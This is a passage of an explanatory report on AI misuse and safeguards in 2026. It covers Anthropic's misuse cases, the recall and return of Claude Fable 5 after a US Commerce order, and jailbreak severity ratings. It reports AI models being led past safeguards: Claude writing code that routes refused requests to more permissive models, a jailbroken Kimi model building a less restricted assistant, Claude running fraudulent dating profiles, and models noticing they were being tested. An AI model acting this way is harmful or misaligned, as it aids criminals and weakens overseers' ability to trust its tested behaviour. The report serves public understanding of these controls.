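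Resellers make identity checks less useful, because the person the provider checks may not be the one using the model. The orthopoxvirus application came through an account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers. Criminals can also use somebody else's account. In one of Anthropic's hacking cases, attackers stole a company's API key, the credential that lets its software use Claude, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

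Refusals worked best when the harmful purpose was obvious. Claude refused nine of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian operator building spying software. Anthropic's controls were less consistent when the operator split the work into smaller tasks across later sessions. The Frontier Model Forum had warned of this weakness, and FAR.AI's comparison did not test for it.

Some deception could not be detected from any single conversation. A company in China used Claude to run fake profiles on dating apps that it advertised as fully human. In two weeks, more than 4,700 of these profiles talked to at least 25,000 people. The instructions resembled those for ordinary role-play, and Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange that Anthropic sampled. To detect the fraud, a filter would have needed information about the business as well as the messages.

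Anthropic says it used its findings to improve its controls, and it recently introduced classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development. It had already given recent models, notably Claude Fable 5, broader restrictions on biology because it could no longer rule out that they could help experts with dangerous research. Apart from one case of distillation, none of the misuse in the report involved Fable or the more powerful Mythos models. Their stronger controls may explain this, but so may their shorter or more limited availability, or misuse that Anthropic missed.

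The report can't show how common misuse is, because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases. It also relies on the company's own account of its users and how well its controls worked. But Anthropic reports several failures that reflect badly on it, which makes the account more credible than a list of successful bans would be.

### Withdrawing a model or an account

OpenAI could restore the earlier GPT-4o for every user in April 2025, but it could not recall gpt-oss-120b. Özcan and colleagues report that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with refusals removed appeared after its release.

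OpenAI's update made GPT-4o worse for everybody, whereas other people deliberately altered gpt-oss. The comparison shows how much more a provider can do about a hosted model, but because the problems were different, it doesn't show which model caused more harm.

Restoring a hosted model does not undo what people have already done with it. A consultant, probably based in Mali, used Claude to help build a surveillance platform for the country's intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, but the platform runs on the intelligence service's own computers with other models, so the ban did not shut it down.

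Releasing a model to fewer people at first has had a benefit that is easier to count. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, and gave selected defenders access. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a similarly capable model. Each vulnerability still has to be fixed after it is found, and nobody knows how many of them attackers would have used.

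The head start that defenders get when a developer restricts access to a model may be getting shorter. The UK AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. A developer that restricts access for this purpose therefore has to get the model to defenders quickly.

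### What the tests did not predict

The tests of hosted models measured how hard each company's controls were to defeat, but not how easily a user could switch to a different model. The operator of the chikungunya platform automated that switch by sending biology requests to more permissive models. A check before each new version of the platform failed if a request that Claude would refuse still reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code for this system, which the operator had presented as a way to deal with excessive refusals.

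This is a problem for Clymer and colleagues' method of estimating risk, in which controls help by using up an attacker's time. Once the switch is automatic, a refusal takes up almost none of the user's time. The control still prevents some harm if the alternative is less capable, as it was for the bird flu researcher, but very little if another company offers an equally good model with weaker controls.

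A jailbreak can also lead to further loss of control without much more work by the attacker. The security company Mindgard spent a week testing Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi 2.6, CBS News reports. After the jailbreak, the model gave dangerous information about weapons but still refused to give some help that would directly cause harm. It then created an assistant with fewer restrictions, which gave more detailed answers. This was one demonstration by a company that sells protection for AI systems, and it doesn't show how often this would happen. But it suggests that testers should let a jailbroken model keep working, because grading only its first answers could underestimate the damage.

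The tests were also poor predictors of how controls would affect defenders. No one could have told from FAR.AI's comparison or Anthropic's average refusal rate that closed models would block Hugging Face's investigation of the July 2026 break-in, or that Hugging Face would turn to open-weight models.

GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten attack-building tasks, which CAISI treated as a weakness in the model's controls. A company studying how intruders got into its servers could choose the model because it doesn't refuse such tasks. A provider that hosts its model could reduce this conflict by giving vetted security teams a less restricted version, but it would need to approve them in advance because they would have no time to wait for an identity check during an emergency.

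## The recall and return of Claude Fable 5 in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic began approving security teams in advance, offering Claude Mythos Preview only to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend critical software. By June the programme had grown from about 50 organisations to about 200, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026). Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks told the site that 200 was too few to make much difference to the industry. He thought defenders could work as fast as attackers only when all of them could run such a model on their own code.

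Claude Fable 5 was Anthropic's attempt to provide that wider access. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing controls strong enough for a public release. Fable 5 was available for three days before a government order led Anthropic to withdraw it, and it stayed offline for nearly three weeks.

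### One model with two sets of controls

On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two forms. Mythos 5 went to Glasswing members with the cybersecurity controls lifted. Fable 5 went to the public with new classifiers that screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for attempts at distillation. When a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it and the user saw a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

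Comparing that figure with the 0.05% of requests that Anthropic's classifiers refused in January exaggerates the difference, because a session contains many requests. If each request had an independent 0.1% chance of being flagged, a session of 50 requests would have about a 5% chance of at least one reroute.

Anthropic set the cybersecurity classifiers to flag many requests that were probably harmless. This safety margin was larger than for any earlier model. It also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a prompt that gets only slightly past the classifiers can unlock the harmless requests in the margin but not the dangerous ones beyond it.

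The biology classifier was even broader, and sent most questions about biology or chemistry to Opus 4.8. Anthropic was worried about well-funded groups as well as novices, and the model had shown unexpected ability. In one test, Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a viral shell used in gene therapy, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) concluded that without controls the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Building a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months, so the company accepted the false positives.

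Before the launch, participants in a bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one during brief testing. Anthropic said at the time that preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible, and that it aimed to make them slow and expensive enough that it could catch them. To help detect them, it required business customers to let it keep their data for 30 days, which some disliked.

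### A restriction users could not see

Anthropic designed another of Fable 5's controls so that users would not notice it. If someone asked for help with developing frontier AI models, Anthropic's system made the answer less useful, for example by altering the prompt or the model's internal activity. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reproduced the passage of the system card that disclosed this. Anthropic expected the control to affect about 0.03% of traffic. It said it worried that Fable 5 would speed up other developers, who might build equally dangerous models with weaker controls.

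AI researchers objected immediately. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued that a company worried about the pace of AI should stop using its own best model for frontier research and let everyone else use it. *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, published in the newsletter Interconnects, described the visible cybersecurity and biology filters as oversensitive but consistent with Anthropic's position, and criticized the hidden filter most strongly.

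A day after the launch, Anthropic announced that it would make the restriction visible. A spokesperson told Fortune, "We made the wrong tradeoff," and apologised. The company kept the restriction, but flagged requests now went to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as flagged biology requests did.

Anthropic's explanation, which Willison also reproduced, was that people can probe a visible control for weaknesses, so it must be robust, which takes time. The company said a hidden control can be narrower and produce fewer false positives. This is a real advantage, but hiding a control also causes problems that a false positive rate does not measure. A researcher who got a poor answer could not tell whether the model lacked the ability or Anthropic had suppressed it. People also could not report false positives they had no way of noticing, so Anthropic would have had little chance to discover an error in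 its 0.03% estimate.

### From one report to a worldwide shutdown

Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, and the US government learned of their report. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The letter required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 inside or outside the United States.

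Anthropic had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company therefore suspended both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover. Its other models stayed available.

The provider's control over a hosted model was therefore very strong but too crude. Anthropic could withdraw a model from a service with hundreds of millions of users, but it could not enforce a narrower rule that depended on information it did not have. It could have collected that information before launch, but this would have made the service less private and less convenient.

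Mythos 5 was easier to restore because Anthropic knew who its customers were. On 26 June, a letter from Commerce exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption did not cover Fable 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Commerce ended the controls on both models on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

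Even a reliable nationality check would have been a poor way to keep out dangerous users. It would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 while blocking a Canadian hospital's security team. Anthropic's misuse cases also showed that resellers and stolen accounts can hide who is really using a model.

### What the jailbreak gave an attacker

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same problems to other models and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code.

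If those tests were sound, the demonstrated jailbreak added almost no risk. However, the tests covered only the examples in Amazon's report, which were flaws that a weak model can find. They do not show what the same technique would have got Fable 5 to do with better-protected software. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the model's unique abilities, but it had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion.

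Accounts of the evidence also differ. Anthropic said in a statement on 12 June that the vulnerabilities were minor and previously known. Mayer Brown, relying on press reports, describes concerns that the jailbreak made it possible to find unknown flaws and write working exploits. The government gave Anthropic only verbal evidence at first, and outsiders cannot settle the disagreement without seeing the report.

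To get the model back online, Anthropic trained a new classifier on the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The classifier blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. Staff from CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, tested the controls from before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This suggests that the department's own specialists did not consider the original controls weak. Their assessment is the most important outside evidence in the case, though the public learned of it through Anthropic, whose controls were being tested.

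The 99% figure measures how often one technique fails, not how much harm the classifier prevents. When the classifier flags a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Anthropic had just found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Unless Opus 4.8's own controls prevented it, a user with the code from Amazon's report might have learned much the same thing from either model. The new classifier would prevent more harm on software whose flaws only Fable 5 could find. Its drawback was that it flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

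The repair took less than three weeks, and nobody could use the technique on Fable 5 in the meantime because the model was offline. But Anthropic had fixed only one known jailbreak. It expects people to find many minor ones and some that unlock a specific harmful behaviour, although FAR.AI's attacks that summer found no universal jailbreak. Anthropic therefore invited researchers to submit jailbreaks through the bug-reporting service HackerOne and set up a team to watch its reporting channels around the clock.

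### Whether the order was warranted

The government never published its letter, although the law firm Greenberg Traurig says a US official confirmed that it existed. The government's reasons have to be inferred from the legal grounds that Mayer Brown describes. Commerce relied on a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited an unacceptable risk that the models would reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thought that risk had some factual basis, given reports of the models' offensive abilities.

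There is a reasonable argument for suspending the model first and investigating afterwards, but it supports a short pause better than an order lasting 18 days. If the report had been as serious as the government feared, each day of delay would have given attackers another day with the model, whereas a mistaken suspension could end as soon as someone recognised the mistake.

Anthropic complied but objected that a narrow jailbreak should not be grounds for recalling a commercial model. It argued that every company's controls have such weaknesses, so applying the same standard to all of them would essentially stop new releases. It did not dispute that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but it wanted a process set out in law, with clear rules and a technical basis.

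Outside lawyers focused on the order's breadth and secrecy. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce often sends companies private letters restricting exports to particular customers. Commerce had never barred every foreign national worldwide from a product previously free of export controls. It also did not explain why it had singled out Anthropic. Some people suspected a connection to the Department of War's February decision to designate the company a supply chain risk.

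It is doubtful that export law covers the use of a hosted model. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend the department's powers to remote access, which suggests that they did not already cover it. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported that developers and their customers were concerned about how far the government would go. One customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

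The case for a worldwide suspension is weak on the public evidence, though the unpublished evidence might strengthen it. Nobody can say whether the suspension prevented an attack, and a single episode cannot show how often a reported jailbreak justifies withdrawing a model. The episode does show that a government can get a hosted model switched off within a day, at least when the developer is in its own country and obeys.

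Defenders bore some of the harm. Glasswing members lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks, and those outside the United States lost it for longer. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, only certain US organisations could use it, although the programme had expanded to more than 15 countries before the order.

### Deciding which jailbreaks matter

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to describe how serious Amazon's finding was. After the order ended, Anthropic proposed a severity scale, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale scores a jailbreak on four points:

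- how far it takes the user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily someone could obtain it

Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) ratings run from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), according to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026).

Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first point if other models could do the same work. But it might score high for ease of use if it involved little more than asking the model to fix flaws in some code. The overall rating would depend on how the scale combines the points, and a developer and a government could weigh them differently.

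A severity scale also changes what a developer can report. In June, Anthropic said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reported no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak of Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or Opus 5. The claims differ because a universal jailbreak that took great skill to use might not count as critical.

### Testing before release

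The government helped test Fable 5's controls before the launch, so a lack of early access cannot fully explain the dispute. On 2 June, ten days before the order, the president signed an executive order creating a voluntary arrangement for developers and the government to work together on releasing frontier models. Neither the testing nor the executive order settled which test results or later discoveries would justify stopping a release.

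On 30 June, Anthropic promised designated government partners earlier and broader access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security. The partners would be able to test the controls as well as the model, with Anthropic's technical staff working with them. The company also promised to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and to share the new controls it builds in response. These commitments are voluntary, and Anthropic argued that the rules should become law and apply equally to every frontier developer.

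On 26 June another developer announced that, at the government's request, it would first release its new models to a small group of trusted partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. Mayer Brown does not name the company, but the timing fits OpenAI's GPT-5.6. FAR.AI tested the flagship version, Sol, in June and July. Sol's stricter cybersecurity controls, like Fable 5's, can block legitimate work.

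By November, Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, again a single model with two sets of controls. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute and the research groups METR and Frontier Design tested the underlying model before release. The institute therefore had access to this model, despite the September report that Anthropic might withhold new ones. However, the models suspected more often than other recent Claude models that they were being tested. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict.

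### Fewer reroutes, and access for professionals

Anthropic spent the rest of the year reducing the false positives it had accepted in June.

| Release or update | Cybersecurity | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, 9 June | Broad blocking, with a larger safety margin than before | Most questions rerouted |
| Fable 5, 1 July | More harmless coding requests flagged | No announced change |
| Fable 5, 7 August | No announced change | About 85% fewer reroutes |
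| Fable 5.1, September | About 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code | August controls kept |
| Fable 5.2, November | About 60% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 | About 40% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 |

If the biology figures are comparable, every 100 reroutes at launch would have fallen to 15 in August and 9 in November. The same calculation for cybersecurity gives a fall from 100 in July to 16 in November. The July baseline reflects the stricter classifier that Anthropic added after the order, so some of the improvement may only have reversed that change. Both results are rough because Anthropic measured different products at different times.

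For the August update, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's rules with advice from experts and retrained it. Questions to Fable 5 about laboratory results or symptoms were then much less likely to be rerouted. But Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the model was still unusable for professional biology and drug development, because virology, toxicology and molecular design remained off limits. This problem is difficult because medicine often needs dangerous material. For example, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, after isolating toxic components of snake venom.

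Cybersecurity reroutes fell in September partly because Anthropic changed its rules. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities, but still not to write exploits for them. Less than three months after the government's order, Anthropic was offering the public most of what Amazon's jailbreak had obtained. This fits Anthropic's claim that the original controls blocked much low-risk work. It also means that a fall in reroutes doesn't measure accuracy alone, since a classifier flags fewer requests when the rules are loosened. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's controls are as robust as Fable 5.1's, but has given no figure for how many harmful requests each version misses.

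The reductions also had a commercial motive. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

Anthropic now runs two verification programmes that give approved professionals models with fewer controls in their field. The Cyber Verification Program is for security teams, and the Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government, is for biologists. By November, organisations could apply to use Mythos 5.2 through either programme, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. For biologists who have not yet been approved, the main alternative is an Opus model, even if they receive free credits through Anthropic.

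Anthropic also offers some of Mythos's abilities without approving each customer. Its business customers can use Claude Security, which runs on Mythos 5.2 and scans their code for vulnerabilities. They get help with one defensive task instead of open access to the model.

The 30-day data rule proved harder to keep. Anthropic had said in June that it needed the data to investigate jailbreaks and detect attacks spread over many requests. In September it announced a system that lets customers store the data themselves while automated monitoring runs on it. That system was still in private testing in November, and in the meantime eligible customers could use the models without Anthropic retaining any of their data. This left Anthropic with less evidence to examine if one of those customers' accounts was misused.
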